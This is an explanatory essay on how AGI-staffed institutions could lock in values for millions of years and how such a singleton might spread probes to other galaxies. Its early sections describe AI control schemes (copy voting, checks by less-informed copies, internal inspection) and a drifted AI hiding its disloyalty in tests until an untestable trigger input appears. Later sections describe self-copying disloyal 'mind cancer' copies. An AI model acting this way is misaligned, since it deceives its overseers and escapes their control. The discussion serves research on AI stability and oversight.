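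For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind and give each a different summary of the case, with the arguments in a different order. If their verdicts differ, the order or wording has probably influenced them. The copies could then discuss the case and vote. With eleven copies, each with an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if a misleading argument had a 90% chance of persuading each copy, the majority would accept it about 99.97% of the time. Voting removes random drift but not shared weaknesses, and identical copies share nearly all of their weaknesses.

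To catch shared errors, the institution could have a less-informed copy check a better-informed one. The less-informed copy would get an accurate summary of what the other copy now wanted, and would object if this broke a rule that it had never wanted broken. If a particular argument kept causing trouble, the institution could train simple filters to recognise the argument and block it from reaching its systems. A very cautious institution could stop all philosophy that might change its values, or even all technological progress. Even incoherent values could last under such a regime, because nobody would be able to discover the flaw.

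A system that had already drifted might hide the drift during tests. Testers at least as capable as the system could usually keep it unsure whether it was being tested. But some inputs are easy to recognise and practically impossible to produce in a test, such as the factors of certain very large numbers, and a disloyal system could wait for one before acting. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise a system whenever such an input appeared, and would also use tools to inspect its internal workings. They think an institution willing to pay for it could probably develop AGI that could be inspected this way. Constant resetting and testing might seriously harm the systems if they are conscious, a question that Finnveden and colleagues raise but do not try to settle.

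They are less confident in this step than in the other two. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

### Why exact copies hardly evolve

Exact copying would also leave selection with little to act on. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, made this argument in reply to Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger held that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much pressure there would be, and used Price's equation to answer. In its simplest form, the equation is:

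change in the average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

The covariance is the correlation between fitness and the trait, multiplied by the standard deviation of each. Suppose every AI system in an institution has a score for its attachment to the founding values. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, relative fitness has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation is −0.5, the average score falls by half a point per generation. If near-exact copying reduces the two standard deviations to 0.001 points and 0.00001, the average falls by only 0.005 points in a million generations, even if the correlation stays the same.

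Yudkowsky adds that designers could encrypt the copying instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole message. A copying error would then produce a machine that did not work, instead of one that worked slightly differently. He contrasts this with corporations, which compete fiercely and sometimes create offshoots. Those offshoots resemble their parent companies too loosely for small advantages to accumulate over many generations.

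Selection also needs frequent births, but Yudkowsky expects self-copying machines to run out of material. Even a machine the size of an atom could double fewer than 170 times before using up the Earth. At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, this would take about two days. He suggests that less than one more generation might then pass before the Sun died.

This argument depends largely on there being few generations. Yudkowsky gives the example of a faulty machine that copies itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, and treats its advantage as too small to matter. If the machines went on copying and dying at that pace, the faulty kind would grow from one in a million to half the population in roughly 63,000 years, which is a short time for an institution meant to last millions of years.

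Metzger (2004), in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, objected that many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and still evolve. He also expected death to remain common, especially when badly prepared entities met better prepared ones. This is a good objection where many powers compete, but an institution without rivals could prevent such encounters. Nightly resets would not restart evolution either, because a worker that had drifted would leave no descendants.

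Selection could still act in two ways. First, workers might inherit something besides the saved file. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes how a faulty robot arm could build other arms with the same fault, although the blueprint never changed. In an AI-run institution, the notes and records that one set of workers left for the next might have a similar effect. Second, a reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that selection can be dangerous without producing anything complex. If a single mutation removed the switch that stops a self-copying machine, its descendants could multiply out of control.

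### Preventing disruption

The third step assumes the institution already has unchallenged military and economic power. Past governments fell to invaders, their own soldiers or uprisings, and they changed course when leaders died or new technology favoured different values. Hitler's planned "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other states defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a worldwide institution staffed by loyal AI systems would face almost none of these threats. No other states would be left to invade it, and its AI officials would not age or join a coup.

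Natural disasters are rare, but an institution could expect some over such long periods. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that the risk of natural extinction or permanent collapse is about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one such disaster in a million years would be 63%. Their case therefore depends on an AI civilisation being hardier than a human one. Biological diseases would not affect it. Asteroids and large volcanic eruptions endanger the whole world mainly by raising dust that blocks sunlight for several years, and nuclear power or stored fuel could keep the computers running until the dust cleared.

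People who opposed the institution might be a greater threat. In principle, it could assign one AI system to watch each of them. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost would fall to about $19 trillion a year after 20 years, and an economy run by AGI might be far larger than today's.

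Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to go so far. They think it could probably survive by preventing anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, gathering a rival army or leaving for space without permission. They are least certain about computer attacks, because a flaw in centrally controlled software might cause worldwide damage that a more divided world would avoid.

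The institution would eventually have to leave Earth, because the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years. It could settle a few nearby star systems and still exchange messages within years. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the risk of meeting a stronger alien civilisation. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, since a society could last that long without any growth or new technology.

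### How likely anyone is to build it

These claims are about what founders could do if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed, not whether anyone will do it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution they could never change. They also acknowledge that most people might reach similar moral views after enough thought, in which case it would matter less who built the institution.

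They do give reasons to expect lock-in, the simplest being that a small yearly chance adds up. With a 0.1% chance each year of entering a lasting stable state, a society would have more than a 99% chance of doing so within 5,000 years. If the yearly chance instead fell and stayed close to zero, something would have to be keeping it there, which would itself be a kind of stability. This makes it likely that some feature of society will eventually become fixed, but not that the feature will be anyone's full set of values.

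Stability might also arise with little deliberate effort. Finnveden and colleagues describe a world where no major technologies are left to invent, people no longer die of old age, and AI systems can serve any goal equally well. If everyone had equally capable agents, people's values would have little effect on who gained power, so competition would select only weakly among values, even without a ruler.

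MacAskill goes further and argues that events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to have lasting effects of this kind. People have never had much control over the distant future because they die, cannot decide what their successors will value and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. AGI would make such institutions possible, and people who became immortal could keep control themselves. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

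People may also gain control over what their successors value, because most new minds will probably be AI systems with preferences that somebody chose. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely supported him, so he would hardly need to watch it. Democracies might have a milder version of the same problem. If moral progress depends on new generations who were not designed to agree with their elders, people could end it by designing their children to share their own values too closely. People might also modify themselves. For example, a believer could make her faith immune to all evidence and give herself a wish never to undo the change.

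MacAskill adds that sources of disruption may disappear. New inventions will destabilise fewer governments once little remains to be invented, and competition may end if one power dominates or if defence keeps its advantage over attack indefinitely.

Leaders could build up to permanent control in stages. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then for another forty, and so on. To be likely to last, the government would also need its risk of losing power to fall from one period to the next. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would have only about a 6% chance of surviving for a billion years, even with each period twice as long as the last. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, the government would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

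MacAskill's historical examples show that leaders often try to entrench their values, but are weaker evidence that the entrenchment lasts. Mary I burned Protestants to restore Catholicism in England, and within a few years Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. His case therefore depends on new technology making lasting entrenchment much easier than before.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from humanity. He presents this figure as a personal judgement, not the result of a model. Variance measures how far possible outcomes spread around their average. Because it uses squared distances, a fall of a third would narrow the standard deviation by only about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100.

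### Decay and rivalry inside the institution

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson (2022) replies that living forever does not keep anyone's values the same. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but it still tends to decay as people revise it and use it in new settings. Long life does not guarantee power either. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

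This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on immortality alone. It has less force against an institution that can restore its original officials and have them inspect their successors, which no firm or nation has ever been able to do. But restored officials would still have to understand a world that had changed since they were saved. Unchanged software often fails in the same way because everything around it has changed.

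Hanson also doubts that anyone will acquire the necessary power. He thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's book that could produce it is a single AI system suddenly becoming far more capable than everyone else, which he considers unlikely. The institution described in *AGI and Lock-in* does not require such a leap, since the leading powers could set it up by agreement. They would first have to overcome the obstacles to bargaining that Assadi describes, though AI systems that both sides trusted to enforce a deal might help.

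Even an institution that began well might deteriorate. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson argues that when outside competition weakens, political factions have more freedom to fight one another and to seek wealth through influence instead of useful work, and rulers can silence critics more easily. Bostrom similarly pointed out that a singleton would have no neighbours to put pressure on it. A decaying institution would at least give its opponents an opportunity, but Hanson later conceded in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had overlooked the most worrying possibility, a world government that had bad values and was good at pursuing them.

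An essay in the magazine Palladium argues that no singleton could hold together, because minds and states stay united only while they face outside resistance. A singleton would still need separate departments, and they would compete for space and resources even if they agreed about ultimate values. For example, one might want to build with conventional industry and another with self-copying machines, and they might have to build both systems to find out which did better. With no outside threat, each department would try to gain power over the others. If they went to war, they would lose any values that did not help them win.

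The prediction fits human organisations fairly well. Officials care about their careers, their colleagues and their budgets, so two agencies serving the same country can still sabotage each other. AI departments that cared only about the institution's goals would have less reason to do so. They might disagree about which technology was better, but either would rather lose the argument than win a war that ruined what both wanted. The danger returns if each department has a goal of its own, such as protecting its region. Finnveden and colleagues give this as a reason to be cautious about running the institution with human emulations, since each copy of a person may put its own happiness first.

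Competition could also begin with one disloyal system, a danger Millidge calls mind cancer. Suppose an institution is run by a billion copies, and one starts reproducing for itself, doubling its numbers every month. After a year there are 4,096 disloyal copies, and a random inspection of one copy in a thousand has about a 98% chance of finding at least one, if the inspectors can recognise it. After two and a half years, half of all the copies are disloyal. Yearly inspections might therefore be enough, but inspections every three years would come too late. Faster reproduction would require more frequent inspections, since disloyal copies that doubled every day would make up half the population within a month.

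*Palladium*'s essay also appeals to mathematics. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for designs that would provably keep their goals and cooperate with copies of themselves, and the essay regards the programme as a failure. One obstacle was Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. An agent relying on such a system could therefore have trouble justifying complete trust in a successor that reasoned the same way. The theorem rules out some guarantees, but it does not show that goals must drift. *AGI and Lock-in* claims only a high probability of success, based on tests, resets and outside checks.

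The essay's most persuasive argument is that success changes the world in which a value has to apply. Americans still value liberty, but the idea was much clearer in the eighteenth century than it is now. Resets cannot solve this, because the restored original may have no settled opinion about situations its founders never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues would let a central group of interpreters decide such cases, so that parts of the institution did not fight over conflicting answers. The institution would remain united, but its values could still change a great deal through a long series of reasonable rulings, and it might have to halt progress altogether to prevent that.

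### Changing values on purpose

Preserving the founders' opinions exactly may not be desirable. People often change their values because they have learned something, and many would want an institution to be able to do the same. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could let its values change only through a few processes that its founders endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection.

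Learning is hard to distinguish from drift. Suppose somebody had saved the mind of an eighteenth-century legislator who thought only men should vote. A later copy studies two centuries of history and changes its mind. The original hears an accurate summary of the new view and rejects it, so the check described above would count the change as drift. Founders who wanted to allow such improvements would have to tell the original in advance to defer to better-informed copies on some questions. Each exception would also make the institution more vulnerable to clever but mistaken arguments.

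If careful reflection led everyone to the same conclusions, institutions that allowed it would converge, whatever their starting values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this is possible, for instance if there are moral facts to discover. Their claim that founders could lock in many different sets of values would then hold only for institutions that refused to think about certain questions. Such institutions might be easier to keep stable, and that is a reason to worry about who builds the first one.

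In his book, MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", a period of safety, perhaps lasting centuries, in which people would debate what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. He acknowledges that, paradoxically, some institutions and ideas would have to be locked in to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger of lock-in, because any authority able to protect the debate and restrain competition for centuries could also impose its own conclusions. Hanson expects competition to make values converge eventually, but guesses that central regulators would make them converge much faster. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change people's values.

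## Probes to every reachable galaxy: how far a singleton could spread

An institution able to keep its values for a million years might also carry them to other galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a civilisation with the resources of one solar system could send probes to every reachable galaxy, using a few hours of its star's energy output. They were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of aliens despite the universe's size and age. If travel between galaxies is easy, aliens from millions of other galaxies could have reached us already, which makes their apparent absence harder to explain. The same calculation suggests how far a singleton from Earth might spread if nobody opposed it.

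Nobody could build the machinery today. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do whatever happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task people can do. The first assumption allows for machines that copy themselves, since bacteria and oak trees do so. The second allows for projects of almost any size, because machines could build the machines for the next stage.

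### Taking Mercury apart

Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, gathers material and builds whatever its instructions specify, including copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design by Robert Freitas that would have taken 500 years to copy itself. A replicator could be much lighter, since the smallest acorns weigh only about a gram and each can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. The instructions would take up little of the 30 grams. DNA holds about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram, so a stored mind of 10^15 bits would weigh roughly a microgram, leaving ample room for the spare copies that error correction requires.

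To power the launches, machines would build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate mirrors that orbit the Sun and concentrate its light on generators. The material would come from Mercury:

1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
2. A tenth of the power goes to throwing material into space. Processing and waste take up the rest.
3. Factories turn half of the material into new collectors and place them in orbit, which takes five years.
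4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, with an overall efficiency of one third, and the digging speeds up.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury could be dismantled in 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four. On their figures, a square metre of collector gathers enough energy to lift the material for another in about three days, so the speed of growth depends mainly on the five years needed to process the material. Even if processing took ten years, dismantling the planet would probably take less than a century. Most of the details have little effect on the result because growth is exponential, but such growth requires factories that run and multiply without people.

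### The energy of a launch

According to relativity, a body of mass m has energy mc² when it is at rest, where c is the speed of light. At speed v its energy is γmc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). A launcher has to supply the difference, so:

launch energy per kilogram = (γ − 1)c²

At half the speed of light, γ is about 1.155, and each kilogram needs 0.155 × 9 × 10^16, or about 1.4 × 10^16, joules. Ord estimates that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, so launching one kilogram would take all of that power for 19 minutes. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10^26 joules every second, enough to launch 27 million tonnes. At 80% of the speed of light each kilogram needs about four times as much energy, and at 99% about 39 times as much.

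The launchers would be fixed in place, perhaps as long barrels of electromagnets, so the probes would not carry fuel for departure. They would need fuel to stop, however, and would have to carry it the whole way. If u is the effective speed of a rocket's exhaust, then:

launch mass = final mass × e^(artanh(v/c) / (u/c))

The mass a probe needs in order to stop grows without limit as its speed approaches the speed of light. A fission rocket's exhaust travels at about 4% of the speed of light, so stopping from half the speed of light multiplies the mass about a millionfold, and a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of about 31 tonnes. Stopping from 99% of the speed of light would take a probe heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each of three kinds of rocket to a speed it can handle. They add a fourth design with no braking rocket, which relies on the expansion of space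 to slow it down on the way to very distant galaxies.

| Braking | Launch speed | Probe mass | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Total energy | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 1.1 × 10^29 J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% of c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 1.4 × 10^30 J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% of c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 5.3 × 10^29 J | 2.3 hours |
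| No rocket | 99% of c | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 9.1 × 10^28 J | 24 minutes |

The launch times hold if the swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into useful power and the launchers turn half of that power into motion. The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion design, which is the slowest to launch.

When a replicator arrived, it would copy itself, build another swarm and send a second wave to the stars of its new galaxy. These trips would need much lower speeds. Because every probe would fly directly to its target instead of hopping from one star to the next, two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star, with most of the time spent travelling.

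### How much is within reach

Ord puts the radius of the reachable universe at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower partly because they count only bright galaxies, so comparing volumes is safer. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) gives a limit for light of about 15.4 billion light years, close to Ord's figure. A single launch at half the speed of light could reach about 2% of the volume within Sandberg's limit, compared with about 12% at 80% of the speed of light and roughly two thirds at 99%.

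Slow probes have such a short range because the expansion of space gradually reduces their speed relative to the galaxies they pass. Sandberg finds that a probe launched at half the speed of light would get 86% further if it stopped every billion years and relaunched at its original speed. That would multiply the volume in range by more than six. The stops would also add generations of copying, perhaps dozens on the longest journeys.

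The reachable universe is also shrinking. About three galaxies slip out of range each year, so the 31 years spent dismantling Mercury would cost about 93 of them. As a share of the whole, the yearly loss is only one part in five billion. Ord concludes that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the probes, or the chance of a safe launch, by even that much. Longer delays cost more:

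| Delay before leaving | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. Measurements put w within about 10% of −1. If w were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilisation would have less time than Ord supposes. If w were above −1/3, there would be no limit to the number of galaxies a probe could reach. Values in between would lead to much the same conclusions.

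### Dust, braking and copying

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing one and a half billionths of a gram strikes with the energy of a hand grenade. They assume a probe could survive an impact of that energy but nothing greater. The number of probes needed for one to get through is e raised to the product of the distance, the probe's cross-section and the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies, this gives about 31 probes, which they round up to 40.

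Because the formula is exponential, its result is very sensitive to its inputs. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, the farthest galaxies would need about 31^10 probes each, or some 700 trillion, and launching that many to every galaxy would take the swarm about five billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg say that even leaving the Local Group would then be a problem, but by their own formula, a galaxy a tenth as far away would still need only 31 probes. Slower probes can also survive heavier grains, so at 80% of the speed of light, about 20 probes per galaxy would probably be enough.

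The assumed cross-section is harder to accept. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that a probe can fold up to present only one square centimetre to the dust ahead. For the 5-kilogram design, this might mean a needle some metres long, but a 35-tonne probe made mostly of uranium would have to become a rod about 18 kilometres long. A wider probe would hit far more dust, though a heavy one could also carry shielding and withstand larger impacts. Sandberg adds that gas inside a galaxy would act on a fast probe like a beam of protons. At 94% of the speed of light, the gas would deliver about 150 kilowatts per square metre, roughly a hundred times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. One remedy is to launch from staging posts outside the Milky Way, where there is much less gas and dust.

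The fission design assumes that the braking rocket can extract 90% of the energy fission could theoretically provide. Current reactor designs could reach a little over half. At 50%, the same formula gives a probe of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 31. The launch would still take only about two days, but the probes would need more fissile uranium than Mercury is likely to hold. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that they have ignored every other way of stopping, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field.

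The replicator is the least certain part. Unlike an acorn, which grows in soil with air and water, it would have to extract metals from bare rock after a flight of up to billions of years. In case 30 grams is too optimistic, Armstrong and Sandberg also give launch times for a 500-tonne replicator, which range from 754 to 11,400 years. These times are still very short by cosmic standards, but they account only for energy. With fission rockets, these probes would use more than 40,000 times as much uranium as the paper estimates Mercury contains, so they would need another fuel or another way to stop.

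Sending spare replicators protects against accidents but not against a fault in the design. If each replicator independently had a 90% chance of failing on arrival, 44 of them would give a 99% chance that at least one worked. But if they all shared a fatal fault, the singleton would lose every galaxy. It could test landing and copying on asteroids near home, but it couldn't test a billion-year flight.

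### One command or one policy

If the probes work, a single civilisation would occupy millions or billions of galaxies, but it might not be a single agency. A reply from another galaxy could take millions of years, so it is unclear who would suppress a challenger there.

Central command works only over short distances. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, Torres compares a cosmic government to a police force that turns up three weeks after a robbery. A capital on Earth could govern a colony ten light years away if it could wait 20 years for each reply. A reply from Andromeda would take five million years. According to Ord, a probe beyond 8.2 billion light years could never return, and no signal it sent from there could reach home. A sphere of that radius holds an eighth of the reachable universe, so even a probe travelling at the speed of light would lose the ability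 to return or signal home on its way to about seven in eight reachable galaxies.

Alternatively, every probe could carry the same values, and perhaps the same stored mind, and enforce those values wherever it lands. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers this case. In the comments on *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post that builds on Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, its author argues that "single agent" and "multiple agents" are largely two ways of imagining the same system, because even the parts of a single human mind communicate imperfectly. A reader suggests in reply that the future could count as a singleton to the extent that it avoids drifting towards outcomes nobody wants.

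A common policy is more plausible because the scheme has few generations. A 1% advantage per generation multiplies a variant's numbers relative to the rest by only 1.03 over three generations, and by about 1.8 over the 60 generations needed if the probes stopped every billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that settlement by direct flight leaves little room for selection and would be easier to control centrally than settlement by short hops. Their conclusion applies only to the journey, though. After arrival, each colony's inhabitants could multiply, compete and change for billions of years, so the policy would also have to prevent selection within every galaxy.

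With so many colonies, some would probably fail even if each were very reliable. If every galaxy had a one-in-a-billion chance of adopting the wrong policy, about four of the 4.13 billion would adopt it. A rogue galaxy's neighbours would already be occupied, and if Millidge is right that defence has the advantage between galaxies, it could do little to them. The original policy would then survive almost everywhere. But the singleton would have lost its monopoly, and news of the rebellion might take millions of years to reach other galaxies.

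Deliberate change is a bigger problem for unity. Copies of one mind with the same evidence would reach the same decision without communicating, but copies in different galaxies will have different evidence. Suppose one colony finds a convincing argument that the founders were wrong about something. If it acts alone, the colonies no longer follow the same policy. Consulting the others first takes at least 20 million years if they are spread over 10 million light years. The founders could instead forbid such changes, which would preserve unity but prevent the colonies from ever correcting a mistake. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, one speaker suggests that people might want to settle some things for all their descendants while everyone still lives close enough to coordinate.

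Ord estimates that cosmic expansion will cut off contact between groups of galaxies about 150 billion years from now. Before then, neighbouring groups could exchange hundreds of messages and replies, but wars and harmful ideologies could also spread between them. He therefore thinks a civilisation would have to work at keeping its outposts' goals in harmony. Afterwards, the civilisation in each group would have to preserve its values for perhaps trillions of years without outside help. The founders' aims might survive in every group, but no group could check whether they had survived in the others.

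### A government that forbids settlement

A ruler who cared more about staying in control than about reaching distant galaxies might prefer that nobody left Earth. Hanson argues in *Our Likely Future Filter* that a stable and effectively immortal world government could keep colony ships from leaving. He thinks it "seems crazy hard" to let colonists go but constrain them so tightly that they could never challenge Earth or found a galaxy of independent cultures. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* he imagines a long struggle between authorities who enforce a ban on leaving and rebels who try to evade it.

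Armstrong and Sandberg start from a similar fear but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Some groups will want to leave, whether to spread their values or to escape the majority. An antimatter probe of the kind in the table needs about 3 × 10^18 joules including its fuel, roughly three days of humanity's present power use. Pursuers who set off a year later and could travel no faster would never catch it. One successful escape could therefore defeat the ban, since the replicator could build a rival civilisation out of whatever it found. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a dominant group to prevent this by sending "police probes" to most galaxies first to stop anyone else from settling there, even if the group has no other use for the space.

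Whether a controlling government would send out police probes or ban launches depends on whether it trusted its own machines. If stored values can survive billions of years of isolation, the probes would extend its power and prevent others from escaping it. If the values might drift, each probe could found the rival it was sent to prevent, and the government might think it safer to watch every launch site at home. Hanson's ban is most plausible for a government that doubts it could build reliable successors but is confident that it can police one solar system forever.

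In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford explains that the political scientist Daniel Deudney, an opponent of space settlement, fears it would bring interplanetary wars and totalitarian rule on Earth and in space. Crawford takes these risks seriously but would manage them with stronger international bodies and eventually a federation of planets. A federation could leave most decisions to its members, which would help when communication is slow, but like a singleton it would need some way to hold distant members to the common rules.

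A singleton that permanently banned interstellar expansion would give up nearly everything it could ever have used, keeping one star out of at least 10^21. A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could endanger its whole civilisation at once. It might also meet aliens who had expanded. Hanson puts that danger perhaps a billion years away and doubts that it would much influence rulers with more immediate concerns, especially since they could point to the lack of proof that such aliens exist.

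A temporary ban would lose very few galaxies by comparison. If people spent a thousand years on something like MacAskill's long reflection before anyone left, about 3,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would become unreachable. Even a million-year delay would lose only 0.02%. The greater risk is that a government able to stop every launch for that long would have little reason to lift the ban by then.

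## A race for the frontier: Hanson's colonisation model

A ban on leaving the solar system works only if one authority can enforce it. Without such an authority, several groups might set out independently and race for the same stars. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) used economics to argue that if such a race went on long enough, the settlers at the outer edge would be those who cared mainly about staying there, whatever the first settlers had wanted. Hanson (1999) reported in a mailing-list post, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper. In 2008 he was still citing it as a working paper.

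### Hops and stays

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars, that hold resources. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches new seeds towards oases further out. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis they haven't reached, so the first to arrive gets it.

Suppose every hop covers 10 light years at a tenth of the speed of light, so each flight takes 100 years. Settlers who stay 100 years at each star advance 10 light years every 200 years, an average of 0.05c. Settlers who stay only 50 years take 150 years per hop and average 0.067c. After 100,000 years they are about 1,700 light years ahead and have already claimed the stars the slower group is heading for, without the two groups having to fight or even meet.

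Leaving even sooner might not help, because a colony needs time to build seeds and most seeds fail on the way. Suppose one seed in 100 survives a hop, and a colony can launch 50 seeds after 40 years, 100 after 50 or 1,000 after 100.

| Stay at each star | Seeds launched | Average survivors | Average speed | Distance after 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 50 | 0.5 | 0.071c | dies out |
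| 50 years | 100 | 1 | 0.067c | 6,700 light years |
| 100 years | 1,000 | 10 | 0.05c | 5,000 light years |

Settlers who stay 40 years travel fastest, but their numbers halve with every hop, so after ten hops a thousand colonies would dwindle to about one. Those who stay 100 years can multiply tenfold with every hop while there are free stars within reach, but they still fall behind faster settlers. Once a lineage at the frontier has enough offspring to avoid dying out, speed matters more than numbers.

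### The best strategy at the edge

In the full model, colonists choose the length of each hop (x), the time from one landing to the next (T), and the speed (v) and hardness of their seeds. Hardness is a seed's ability to survive collisions and other hazards in flight. The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next stop is:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

T − x/v is the time the colony spends at its oasis, and R is what it has available for seeds by the end of that time. C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number that must set out for one to arrive. Faster or harder seeds cost more, and longer hops destroy more of them. The strategy that remains at the leading edge is the one that solves:

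maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

Suppose each colony at the edge delivered two surviving seeds. Some colonies could launch a little earlier, deliver slightly fewer and pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new edge. This can continue until no surplus seeds are left to trade for speed. At a stable edge, therefore, only one seed from each colony survives on average, however many it launches. All the growth at the oases goes to replacing seeds lost between them.

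Hardness is extremely valuable under these conditions. If each light year carries the same risk, a seed twice as hard faces half that risk, and the number of seeds needed for one to arrive falls to its square root. Where a trillion ordinary seeds would be needed, a million harder ones are enough, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each.

In Hanson's model, if the risk per light year is constant, colonies at the edge launch seeds only after their growth has begun to slow. He suggests the same may apply to the solar system, if the first settlers already have the preferences that the race would favour. They would not leave in large numbers until economic growth reversed its long historical trend and slowed.

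### Falling behind

Even with the best strategy, bad luck will leave many colonists behind the edge, where other settlers have already taken some of the oases. Hanson therefore adds Q, the chance that a seed finds a free oasis. He sets the value U of landing at distance r from the origin and time t equal to:

U(r, t) = max [G × Q × U(r + x, t + T)]

The value of a landing is the number of seeds it can deliver to the next stop, multiplied by the chance that each finds a free oasis and by the value of landing there. Hanson deliberately leaves out any value from living well at an oasis the colony already has, because he is describing colonists who have kept their ancestors' frontier preferences.

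These colonists stay longer at each oasis, accept poorer ones and put more effort into finding out which are free. Each generation has more colonies than the last but falls further behind on average. If a launch slows an oasis's growth, anyone left there will want to follow as soon as possible. Colonies also won't accept growth below a certain rate, so the wave leaves some oases untouched.

The model has a weak point when the risk per light year is exactly constant, because a seed behind the edge would then always do better to fly on to a less crowded region, and no seed would ever land. Hanson concludes that in this case the model is wrong to treat colonists as indifferent to risk. The result about hardness is unaffected, because it applies at the very edge, where there is no crowding.

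### An explanation for the quiet sky

Hanson also offered the model as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox. He was puzzled that so many resources in space seemed unused. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun had found that matter around each star intercepted less than 1% of its light, and vast clouds of gas and dust also seemed untouched. He found the lack of visitors or radio signals less surprising, since Earth might be an exception and astronomers had searched only a small share of possible signals.

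Hanson's model allows a colonisation wave to have passed through this region long ago. The colonists would have taken whatever supported fast growth and moved on. He compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick tree trunks. Collecting most of a star's light or mining its mass might have taken too long to interest the colonists, and the solar system could be one of the oases they missed.

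The explanation has consequences that astronomers could look for:

- a distant wall of fresh activity where the frontier is now;
- a shortage of resources that support rapid growth, compared with what natural processes should have produced;
- rubbish and old launching equipment where those resources used to be;
- the remains of failed seeds, and exhaust from the successful ones.

When he announced the paper, Hanson wrote that the model predicted many used-up oases and crashed seeds, but the paper reports no observations of either. It also acknowledges a simpler explanation, that civilisations able to start such a wave are extremely rare, in which case nothing about the sky is puzzling.

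A slower second wave might also complicate the model by using resources that the first wave left behind because they took too long to exploit. Hanson calculates that the problem is small if any later wave from the same origin moves at much less than 79% of the first wave's speed. At 79%, it would have filled about half the first wave's volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. A second wave faster than that would have reached most of the leftovers, and he regards this possibility as perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

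### When coordination could still stop the race

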